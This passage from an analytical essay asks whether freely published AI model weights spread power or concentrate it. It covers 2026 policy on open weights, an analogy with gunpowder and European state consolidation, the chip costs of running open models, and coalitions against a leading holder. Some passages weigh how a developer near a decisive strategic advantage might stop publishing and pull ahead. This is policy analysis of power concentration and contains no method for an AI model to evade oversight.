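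Neither motive guarantees that they will keep publishing. Z.ai earned $105 million in revenue in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Investors who pay that much presumably expect large profits later, and free weights make it harder to charge high prices. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, and Mozilla describes this as the first list-price increase for an open model. R Street says Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

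Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The reasoning of Mladenovic and colleagues implies that developers who trail have good reason to publish, but that a Chinese developer would have much more reason to stop if it took the lead.

### What Washington has decided

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about cyberattacks. Both models were offline worldwide for 18 days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and its founder lamented the sudden restrictions on frontier models. R Street argues that such orders mostly drive users to Chinese alternatives.

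Officials in Washington then debated a ban on open weights, but according to Mozilla they decided against it. In July, companies argued for open weights in a public letter. Sources differ on how many signed it, and some signatories, such as Reflection, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, the framework should cover open models first, because nobody can recall them once they are released. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

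An American ban on publishing weights would have little direct effect on the best open models, because most of them come from China. Just Security predicts that a ban would push other countries towards Chinese models. Whether followers can still download a model close to the frontier in 2028 probably depends more on the Chinese government and a few Chinese companies than on the American government.

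### Would a developer about to win stop publishing?

A developer close to a decisive strategic advantage would have very little reason to publish its best weights. Publishing them would bring some outside help it hardly needed and give its rivals the means to stop it. Kokotajlo's prediction that leading companies will go quiet early in takeoff rests on similar reasoning. A leader that did not want to dominate anyone might still publish on principle, but others would be unwise to rely on that.

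The leaders already keep their best weights secret, so followers would lose little if that continued. Followers would lose much more if the leaders stopped selling access to their models, because they could no longer train on the models' answers or study the leaders' products. Anthropic has already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although it gave security as the reason.

A leading company has strong reasons to keep selling access to its model. Revenue pays for chips, and a company that left the market with a four-month lead would lose its customers to its rivals. Leaving would make sense only if the model were worth more in private use, for instance because it greatly accelerated the company's own research, or if a government paid for it. The company might also not realise how close it was to a decisive advantage, and keep selling until it had lost the chance.

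Weaker developers could respond by publishing more and pooling their discoveries. By the reasoning of Mladenovic and colleagues, this would do them little harm, because their most important rival would be too far ahead to learn much from them. But they could share only what they had discovered themselves.

Suppose the leader's withdrawal cut d from 3 to 1. If the leader kept gaining 15 points a year, the gap would grow from 5 points to about 11 in a year. If the leader had withdrawn because its research was now twice as fast, the gap would grow to about 21 points instead. Followers would still have every model they had downloaded, but the leader would be pulling ahead just as copying became harder.

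## How gunpowder and other widely known weapons produced larger states

Anyone with saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal could make gunpowder. The economic historian Philip Hoffman notes in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that it originated in China and that armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly. Yet many historians believe that gunpowder favoured big states over small ones and helped reduce the number of independent powers in Europe. They argue that most rulers could copy the weapon, but few could afford to use it on the necessary scale.

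### The cost of keeping up

In the Middle Ages, a minor lord in a stone castle could often hold out for months against a king. Siege guns made this much harder. In 1449 and 1450, a French army with a large artillery train took Normandy back from the English in about a year.

Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a fortress with low, thick walls and angled bastions from which defenders could fire along the face of the wall. It resisted cannon well but was ruinously expensive. Siena began a large programme of these fortifications in 1553. When Florentine and imperial troops attacked the following year, Siena had too little money left for the army it needed, and Florence soon took over the republic.

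According to Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) argued that nation states arose because powerful siege guns raised the fixed costs of defence until local rulers could no longer survive on their own.

The more people a state has, the less each must pay toward a fixed cost. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a typical European state in 1490 had about 300,000 inhabitants. If modern fortresses and guns cost 600,000 coins a year, that state has to raise two coins from each person, while a state of 3 million needs only a fifth of a coin from each. If people can bear a tax of one coin, no state with fewer than 600,000 inhabitants can keep up. A technology's minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which an owner can use it without a serious cost disadvantage.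 According to Bean's theory, gunpowder raised the minimum efficient scale of war, even though the recipe was freely available.

Large states also have less border to defend for their size. If two territories have the same shape and one has four times the area, its border is only twice as long.

Historians call these changes in warfare the military revolution, but disagree about what it consisted of and when it happened. Michael Roberts, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, emphasised the infantry drill of Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus, which required trained, regularly paid soldiers. Geoffrey Parker emphasised siege guns and the new fortresses, which took large armies to surround. Abramson lists others who put the decisive changes as early as the start of the Hundred Years War in 1337 or as late as 1660 to 1710. Almost any growth in the size of states would seem to fit one of these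 dates.

### From guns to taxes to officials

A medieval king could tell his vassals to bring their own horses and armour, but he couldn't expect them to bring siege guns. He had to buy the guns, store the powder and pay the gunners in peace as well as war, so he needed money every year. To collect a regular tax, he needed officials who knew who owned what, others to gather and count the money, and courts to settle disputes. These officials made the next war easier to fund, and a permanent army could help them deal with people who refused to pay.

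France followed a somewhat different order. Charles VII secured a tax for his troops in 1439 and kept collecting it without asking for consent again. He set up permanent cavalry companies in 1445, a few years before he recovered Normandy with the help of his guns. A king who could already tax could buy artillery much more easily. Guns and taxes probably reinforced each other, and it is hard to say which came first.

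The sociologist Charles Tilly summarized the process as "War made the state, and the state made war." Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) quotes his longer description, in which rulers spent centuries creating loyal staffs and gathering information about their countries. In a 1985 essay, Tilly adds that popular resistance forced would-be rulers to offer protection and accept limits on what they could do.

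*State Capacity* (2015), the published version of Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2012), points out that wars were frequent long before 1500 without producing strong tax systems. It argues that war was not yet expensive enough. When money matters little in battle, a good tax system is a poor investment, because a poorer enemy may win and take the proceeds. Once money decides wars, rulers of cohesive countries invest heavily in taxation. Rulers of divided countries have to overcome many local powers before they can tax anyone, so they fall further behind. More expensive weapons therefore widened the gap between states that all knew how to make them.

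War did not improve taxation everywhere. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) found that the effect depended on whether a country's form of government suited its economy. Representative governments could raise a lot of money in commercial, urban countries, while authoritarian ones did better in rural countries. Poland, a rural country whose noble assembly could block taxes, raised very little for its size, and its neighbours eventually divided it up.

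### When did the small states disappear?

Tilly's count is the most famous evidence that European states consolidated. The Theopolis Institute cites him as counting about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and twenty-something in 1900. In a later book, he counted 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Merchants and Mechanics gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, depending on what counts as a state, and about 30 for 1890. Germany alone had 69 free cities and many bishoprics and duchies.

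These counts all show a huge fall in the number of states, but not when it happened. Abramson mapped every European state he could identify from 1100 to 1790, counting a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could tax and had its own executive. His data include 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18 percent in three centuries. If about 30 remained in 1890, the number fell by about 86 percent in the next century. Europeans had used cannon for more than four hundred years by 1790, so cannon can't be the whole explanation.

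Abramson finds that the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. The average area more than doubled over the last four centuries of that period because a few states had become very large.

In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues argue that counting states gives too much weight to tiny ones. They instead measure territorial concentration by squaring each state's share of Europe's land and adding the squares. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equally large states that would produce the same concentration.

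| Period | Concentration | Equivalent number of equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1490 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1790 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Nineteenth century | Above 0.3 | About 3 |
| Second World War, at its peak | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Cold War | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| After the Soviet and Yugoslav break-ups | 0.17 | 5.9 |

The first two figures come from Abramson's data and the others from a historical atlas, so small differences between them mean little. But control of the land clearly became far more concentrated between 1490 and 1790, while the number of states hardly changed. Concentration is a better measure than the number of states for judging whether anyone can dictate to the rest, and the same would be true of holders of AI.

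Cederman and colleagues suggest that states later became smaller because nationalism broke up empires and international norms made conquest less acceptable. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, Europe was about as fragmented as it had been in the early seventeenth century, even though weapons were more expensive than ever.

### Was it war, and was it guns?

Cederman and colleagues matched border changes to 346 wars between states. States that spent at least a quarter of their time at war became much larger than more peaceful ones. Large states gained more territory in wartime than in peacetime, and those that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. Sweden, for example, extracted so much from the German lands it occupied in the Thirty Years' War that it hardly had to raise taxes at home. In Hirshleifer's terms, conflict seems to have been decisive enough for victories to build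 on each other, though distance and rough terrain slowed the process.

Abramson found that large states were more likely to disappear than small ones, which seems to contradict the theory. Cederman and colleagues explain this by separating war from peace. Small states disappeared far more often than large ones in wartime, but the reverse was true in peacetime, when states could end through dynastic unions or other peaceful changes.

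Inheritance law strongly affected the size of states. When the counts of Nassau divided their land among their sons, one state became two in 1255, and one of those became three in 1303. Once the eldest son inherited everything, lands stayed together, and a marriage could unite two countries without war. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory this way, although they later conquered a great deal from the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war from 1490 to 1790, while Prussia grew mostly by conquest.

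There is good evidence that war enlarged the great powers, but weaker evidence that gunpowder did, because Cederman and colleagues measured wars and borders, not the cost of weapons. They found that the link between war and expansion tended to strengthen from one century to the next after 1400. Gunpowder could explain this trend, but so could any other cause that grew over the same period, such as better administration.

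### Rich cities and hired armies

Critics of the theory say that economic change decided how large states became. Abramson points out that states needed money to fight, and that the richest states were often small. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 percent greater than France's and more than double England's. Genoa raised an army of 40,000 men in 1295, whereas the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had an estimated 14,000. The Genoese example is too early to be evidence about cannon, but the Venetian one counts strongly against equating territory with power.

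To test the role of cities, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and found more states where cities grew. Because independence may also help a city grow, he used slow changes in temperature that made wheat easier or harder to grow. These changes affected how many townspeople a place could feed but presumably had no direct effect on its borders. He estimated that doubling a square's urban population added roughly 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. Merchants had the money to resist kings, and large territorial states formed mainly where towns were weak.

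Small states could also hire soldiers. A city that needed an army for one summer could pay a mercenary captain, who kept his men together by working for other employers the rest of the time. These employers shared the fixed cost of a trained force, so none of them had to be large. Cederman and colleagues reply that by the eighteenth century most great powers had professional standing armies. A city could still hire troops, but matching an army of 150,000 men would take far more money.

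Groups of towns could share costs directly, but they had to agree on what to do. In 1388 the Swabian League, an alliance of southern German towns, lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force. According to Abramson, the League lost partly because some forty commissioners had to approve its manoeuvres.

Spruyt thinks in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that any explanation has to include war, trade and finance, and the ideas that made rule seem legitimate. Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues build a model in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of the States System* in which rising productivity changes the type, size and number of states. Economic explanations do not really refute Bean's reasoning, because expensive weapons set a minimum budget for an independent power, while trade and finance determined who could meet it. A minimum budget does not imply a minimum territory, since the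 Dutch Republic was tiny but could borrow cheaply enough to fight Spain for eighty years.

### Large empires in Asia

The idea that expensive guns favour large states seems to fit Asia better than Europe. Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Babur used cannon and matchlocks to win the battle of Panipat in 1526, which began Mughal rule in northern India. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. By 1590 Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified the country after more than a century of civil war.

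The label "gunpowder empires", which some historians give the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal states, exaggerates the role of guns. The Safavids conquered Persia after 1501 mainly with tribal cavalry. They had few firearms when they lost to the Ottomans at Chaldiran in 1514, and only later built up a strong force of gunners. The Ottomans were a major power before they had good siege guns, and China first became a single empire some 1,500 years before anyone had a cannon.

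Europe had equally good guns, but nobody unified it. Geography, a common explanation, may have slowed conquest without being enough to prevent it. Mountains, seas and peninsulas protect many European countries, but Japan is a chain of mountainous islands, and China is on the whole more mountainous than Europe.

The historian William McNeill thought that new fortresses helped keep Europe divided. In Asia, a ruler with siege guns could often take his rivals' strongholds before they developed a defense. In Europe, Italian engineers designed fortresses that could resist the guns within a few decades, and the design spread quickly. A great power could afford fortresses that another great power would need months to take, while a small state might go bankrupt building them. On this view, the same technology removed small competitors and protected large ones from each other, which roughly matches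 the concentration figures for 1490 to 1790. Coalitions against the strongest power also helped keep Europe divided.

### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman wanted to explain why Europeans came to dominate a technology that so many others had. He models war as a contest in which, as he puts it in Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, a ruler's chances improve with effort. A simple version uses Hirshleifer's formula with m equal to 1. Each ruler who enters pays a fixed cost b for an army and a tax system, then decides how much more to spend on winning a prize worth P. If n equal rulers enter and each spends whatever is best for itself, each can expect to gain:

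P/n² − b

This gain is positive only if n is smaller than the square root of P/b. With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 2, up to seven rulers can compete. At a fixed cost of 10, only three can. At 30, even two rulers would lose money by fighting each other, so one can remain unopposed. Fixed costs limit the number of serious competitors, but they have to be very high compared with the prize before only one is left. Rulers who stay out of the contest might still survive as neutrals or clients, as many small German states did.

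In the model, unequal rulers can also stop competing. Suppose it costs one of two rulers three times as much to raise and use each unit of force, perhaps because nobles resist his taxes. He would win a quarter of the time and could expect to gain 6.25 before paying the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 10, he gives in without a fight, and the stronger ruler has little reason to spend more.

Hoffman argues that armies improve their weapons mainly by using them and learning from the results. Rulers who keep fighting near-equals therefore learn much faster than a ruler with no serious rival. After the Tokugawa family defeated its last major opponents in 1615, Japan was at peace for more than two centuries, and its firearms changed very little.

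Rivalry led to rapid progress in gunpowder weapons only where rulers fought often, spent heavily on war, relied on gunpowder more than on older weapons, and were free to adopt one another's improvements. According to a review of Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* in Insight Turkey, only western Europe met all four conditions without interruption from 1400 onwards. China collected little tax and concentrated on defending itself against nomads, so it spent less on its navy, according to another review of the book. It also invested unevenly in gunpowder and had fallen badly behind by the nineteenth-century Opium Wars.

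Hoffman's model explains Europe's progress in gunpowder technology better than its political division. According to H-France, he credits constant warfare with both improving the technology and preventing any single power from dominating Europe. But constant warfare requires several rulers who can afford to fight, so it can't by itself explain why Europe stayed divided. Fortresses, geography and coalitions must also be part of the explanation.

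Europe's balance of power also did not protect anyone outside it. The same contest that kept France from ruling Spain gave both countries weapons that a few men could use to control large populations overseas. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, describe how Europeans gained a comparative advantage in violence through repeated wars, new technology and better ways of paying for war. Rivals that learn from one another can stay fairly equal while everyone else falls far behind.

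### When a ruler needs many soldiers

Most of Europe's small states disappeared in the century after 1790, as governments learned to field much larger armies. In 1793 revolutionary France called up its young unmarried men, and within about a year it had some 750,000 soldiers. Napoleon then eliminated many of the small German states. Railways later let governments move and feed millions of men. Muskets and rifles were cheap, but a state with 300,000 inhabitants had too few people to raise an army of a million.

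Yet these armies may have spread power *within* each state. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski's *Military Organization and Society* (1954) introduced the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses in war. He argued that when a few armoured horsemen can defeat any number of peasants, the horsemen can take most of what the peasants produce. But a ruler who needs a large share of the population to fight has to keep them willing and healthy, so inequality tends to fall.

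In the 1790s France had 750,000 soldiers, a little under 3 percent of its population. In the First World War it mobilised about 8 million men, or around 20 percent. A government can bribe or frighten 3 percent of its people into fighting fairly easily, but it needs considerable cooperation to mobilise 20 percent. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, when their contribution to the war had become hard to ignore.

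In classical Athens, an older example, each warship needed about 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 needed some 34,000. Many rowers were citizens too poor to buy armour, and their importance at sea strengthened their claim to a say in the assembly.

A high ratio of soldiers to population creates an opportunity for popular control, but many states with high ratios have been autocratic. Eighteenth-century Prussia had a very large army for its population and remained an absolute monarchy. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised millions without giving them any political power. Andreski knew that discipline and control from above could cancel the effect of a high ratio, and he expected mass participation to reduce economic inequality more reliably than it produced freedom. Soldiers gain bargaining power only if they can refuse orders together, and a government with an effective secret police can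 make that extremely dangerous.

Mass infantry therefore gave large states a further advantage over small ones, but it also gave ordinary people more influence over the large states. Tilly's count reflects the first effect, and Orwell was describing the second when he observed that the musket helped to make revolutions possible.

### Who can adopt a new way of fighting?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that how far an innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and on how much a military has to change its recruitment, training and methods to use it well. The financial cost includes the price of each unit and depends partly on whether civilian industry has already made the parts cheap.

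| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly to almost everyone | Spreads to flexible organisations, including new ones |
| Expensive | Spreads to rich states, which keep their advantage | Spreads to very few, and the first user may lead for decades |

By the 1920s, navies knew what an aircraft carrier looked like, but to use one they also had to train pilots, coordinate flights from a moving deck and build a fleet around it. Britain, Japan and the United States managed this before the Second World War. The Soviet Union never built a comparable carrier force, although it was a superpower with plenty of engineers.

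Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but an organisation needs recruits willing to die and supporters who will accept the tactic. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers adopted it early in their existence. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never did, although they had explosives and many skilled members. Horowitz thinks this is because older organisations find it harder to change.

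He estimates a military's ability to change from its age, how much it spends on experiments and how narrowly it defines its main task. These are sensible indicators, but they leave a lot of room for judgement. An analyst could call an organisation rigid because it failed to adopt something, and then no case could count against the theory. Another reason the IRA avoided suicide attacks may be that its supporters would have hated them.

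States that cannot adopt a military innovation can ally with a state that has it, stay neutral, or look for a cheap way to counter it. For example, a country that cannot afford an aircraft carrier can still buy submarines and missiles to threaten one.

### A rule for weapons that everyone knows about

A widely known weapon tends to concentrate power in fewer states if using it effectively requires a very expensive force, and if weaker states can neither hire such a force nor find a cheap defence against it. It tends to spread power if a small group can afford everything needed to use it. Its effect on the distribution of power within a state depends mainly on how many willing people the rulers need.

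| Weapon | Smallest effective force | People needed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege guns and new fortresses | Very expensive | Thousands, mostly paid | Fewer great powers and stronger rulers |
| Mercenaries | Affordable for a season | Few of the employer's own people | Rich small states survive |
| Mass infantry | Cheap per soldier, expensive in total | A large share of the population | Larger states, often with more influence for citizens |
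| Carrier fleets | Extremely expensive | Fairly few, highly trained | A handful of naval powers |
| Suicide bombing | Very cheap | Few, but extremely committed | Small groups can do serious harm but rarely rule |

This rule predicts who can compete, but not that one competitor will win. In the three centuries after 1490, Europe went from the equivalent of eleven equal states to about four, well short of one. A weapon's price can also change after it appears. Drones were expensive military equipment in 2000, but by the 2020s a mass market in phone parts and hobby aircraft had made simple ones cheap enough for rebels. Free AI model weights are like the recipe for gunpowder, and access to them matters less than the cost of the chips needed to run them.

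## What size still buys when model weights are free

Using AI involves three costs: a developer has to train the model, someone has to supply the chips that run each copy, and someone has to turn what the copies produce into an effect in the world, such as a repaired network or a drone at the front.

Open release removes only the training cost, and only for models that a developer chooses to publish. That still matters a great deal, because training costs the same whether ten people use the model or ten million. Such fixed costs tend to favour large organisations, as the price of a modern fortress favoured large states. A small firm that downloads a model avoids the training cost, but it still has to pay for chips, and that bill depends on how much work it wants the model to do.

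### What one copy needs

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, is among the most capable open models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, though according to a user's post on Hugging Face it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. The chips still have to hold all the weights, about 1.56 terabytes, in memory. K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models.

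SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the retail rental price of a B300 at $3 an hour, so eight would cost about $210,000 a year. Older chips can cost more in total. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

Once the weights are in memory, the same chips can work on many requests at once, each in effect a separate running copy of the model with its own task. Lambda, another cloud company, measured sixteen B200s handling 32 requests and producing about nine tokens a second for each, faster than most people read.

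The owner can have fewer, faster copies instead. On sixteen newer chips, vLLM served a single user at 118 tokens a second, and at 370 when a small model guessed the next few tokens for K3 to check. But running copies faster reduces the total amount of work the chips do. In tests by SemiAnalysis, each B300 read and wrote a total of 7,855 tokens a second when each user received 30 a second, but only 2,027 when each user received 200. The owner can also let each copy think for longer, which leaves fewer copies free for other problems.

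Buying more chips makes these choices easier, but mostly by letting a firm run more copies of a model. A thousand times as many chips will not make one copy a thousand times faster, because the chips have to exchange data as they work. So a firm with sixteen good chips can probably run one copy of K3 nearly as fast as a giant company.

Larger installations get more work out of each chip. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running K3 on clusters of at least 64 AI chips. At $3 an hour each, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, so a medium-sized company or a small country's ministry can afford to run K3 efficiently, but a lone activist can't. She can buy tokens from a company that runs the model for many customers, but then she is renting the model again.

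### A thousand to one

Suppose A has 100,000 accelerators, B has 100, and both run the same open model. At Lambda's rate of two copies per chip, A can run 200,000 copies and B can run 200. If force is proportional to the number of copies, A has 1,000 times as much of it. The result of a contest between them depends on m, the measure of how decisive superior force is in Hirshleifer's formula:

| m | A's advantage | A's share | B's share |
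|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |

Lowering m from 1 to 0.5 gives B about thirty times as much, but A still takes nearly everything. B would get a third only if m were about 0.1, where superior force hardly matters. Having the same software therefore gives B little protection in a direct contest.

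A may not be able to use all its chips against B, since most of them may be serving customers. If A can spare only one chip in a hundred, its advantage in force is 10 to 1. At m = 0.5, A then gets 76 percent and B gets 24 percent, which is reasonably good for an actor so much smaller than A.

### Who owns the chips

Real differences in computing power are often larger than a thousand to one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17,000 times as much as a firm with 100. Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million, about a quarter of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold.

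Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This estimate misses some chips and compares the rest by their peak speed, so the shares are approximate.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, open models, recommendation systems and much else. A small holder can rent from this pool, but must compete with enormous buyers. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, and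 Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

Both companies have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's total has roughly tripled each year. If they started with a combined 20 percent of the total and continued at those rates, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and funding might run out before then. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

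### How fast are prices falling?

One argument that size matters less is that older abilities have become much cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in 2020 and 10 cents with Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

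Small models have also caught up with older large ones. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about teaching. By June 2025, the open Qwen 3 8B, small enough to run on a good laptop, almost matched the best score of April 2024 at less than 1/400 of the price. Among models costing 10 cents per million tokens, the best score rose from 50 to 82 percent in the same period.

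Researchers disagree about how fast prices are falling overall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI puts the annual fall at thirteenfold. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by only about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

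Some of the disagreement comes from measuring price per token instead of per task. Newer models often generate more tokens before they answer. If the price of a token halves but a model uses three times as many, the task costs 50 percent more. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than some earlier token-based estimates, which ran as high as 900-fold a year.

This can't explain why Zhu's figure is the lowest, since that figure is also a price per token. The studies cover different periods and use different methods. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, while Zhu estimates how prices changed across hundreds of models, including expensive ones. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price of a completed task but could not establish one. The study cannot test Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure, because its token counts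 came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

The lowest cost of reaching a fixed standard is the more useful measure for a small holder with a particular job in mind. Suppose a task costs $1,000 when a model can first do it, and a small firm can afford $10. The firm waits two years if the cost falls tenfold a year, but about nine if it falls by 40 percent a year. Open weights do not remove this delay, because the firm may have the model long before it can afford to run it long enough to finish the task.

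New abilities seem to get cheaper faster than old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of scoring in the highest range on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

The best results keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. In October 2026, *Same Context, Different Agents* compared models on a set of data-analysis tasks. The average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with an open GLM model. Having several agents work together multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the kind of model.

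Ord worries that forecasts of AI progress leave out such costs. He points out that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they used per task grew about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden might not last. Even so, a rich holder can use a new ability widely at once. Poorer holders can do the same later, as the cost falls, but by then the rich one may have something better.

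Cheaper computing also leaves the ratio between two rivals' computing capacity unchanged. If every chip did ten times as much work, B's 100 accelerators would do what 1,000 did before, and A's 100,000 would do what a million did. B could take on many new jobs but would still have a thousandth of A's capacity.

### What extra copies add

Extra copies are most useful for work that divides into separate pieces. With 1,000 times as many copies, A can read 1,000 times as many intercepted messages or probe 1,000 times as many networks. On a single problem, each added copy usually helps less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the computing power a model uses to answer, until they near the maximum. Going from 100 chips to 1,000 would then improve a score about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

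A simple calculation shows when the larger number still matters. Suppose each copy makes one independent attempt at a problem, and a single success is enough:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 100 attempts | With 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 10% |

A's extra copies don't help on the easiest problem, but on one that a single copy solves once in 10,000 tries, A is a hundred times as likely to succeed as someone with 100 chips. A large holder can therefore get results from an open model that someone with 100 chips probably won't, although both run the same weights.

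Two things limit this advantage. Someone has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but very hard for a war plan. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same blind spots, so the hundred-thousandth attempt often repeats an earlier mistake.

### Turning output into effects

Physical production may limit even an actor that runs a huge number of copies. A model can design a drone in an afternoon, but building it still takes motors, explosives and a workshop. A state with 100 accelerators and a large arms industry could field more drones than a software company with 100,000 accelerators and no factories.

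Ordinary businesses run into smaller versions of this problem. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and SlashData, 27 percent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty with open models. Security and compliance was named by 26 percent and maintenance by 24 percent, while only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tools more than small budgets, because larger companies did no better with open models than smaller ones did. Better free tools could therefore help small holders considerably.

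### Which uses reward scale

Scale matters least for tasks that only have to be done well enough. Once a model can translate a contract, diagnose a diseased crop from a photograph or help plan a protest, running a thousand more copies doesn't help someone who needed it done once. Much of a small firm's defence is like this too, since the firm has only its own systems to check, and AISI's search of its own platform cost little. Unfortunately, so are some attacks. If an open model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on the simulated company network, an ordinary criminal could afford to run it.

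Scale matters much more when there are many targets or when success depends on outperforming rivals. Running more copies of a model helps an actor watch a whole population, attack thousands of companies in one night, or compete for the same customers. Scale also helps in AI research, because experiments need chips. If the large developers stopped publishing, an actor with 100 accelerators could not run most of the experiments needed to replace their work.

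## Coalitions against a leader, and coalitions that take over

An actor with 100 accelerators can do little against one with 100,000, but a thousand such actors working together would match it. In the earlier example of repeated conflict, a leader with 24 percent of the resources took nearly everything because its four rivals never combined. If they had combined at the start, they would have had 76 percent, and at the same decisiveness (m = 2) the leader's share would have dropped to 9 percent after one round.

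### Balancing against power and against threats

The idea that weaker states combine against a strong one is very old, but Waltz developed its best-known modern form. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself. A state that becomes much stronger than the others endangers them all, even if its present rulers mean no harm. The others therefore balance against it by allying with one another or building up their own strength. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, calls the build-up internal balancing and notes that military power depends especially on a state's economy and population.

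Suppose three states have 45, 30 and 25 percent of the world's power. The two weaker states have 55 percent together, so they can stop the leader. If the shares are 55, 25 and 20, they have only 45 percent and can't. Alliances also waste some of their strength on disagreements, as the Swabian League did with its forty commissioners. In the first case, the allies lose their advantage if they waste more than about 18 percent of their combined power.

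Waltz's theory does not easily explain the Cold War alliances. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, yet most of Western Europe and Japan sided with it. Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which they judge by another state's strength, how near it is, how suited its forces are to attack, and how aggressive it seems. The Soviet Union was nearer to these allies than the American homeland, which was across an ocean, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany.

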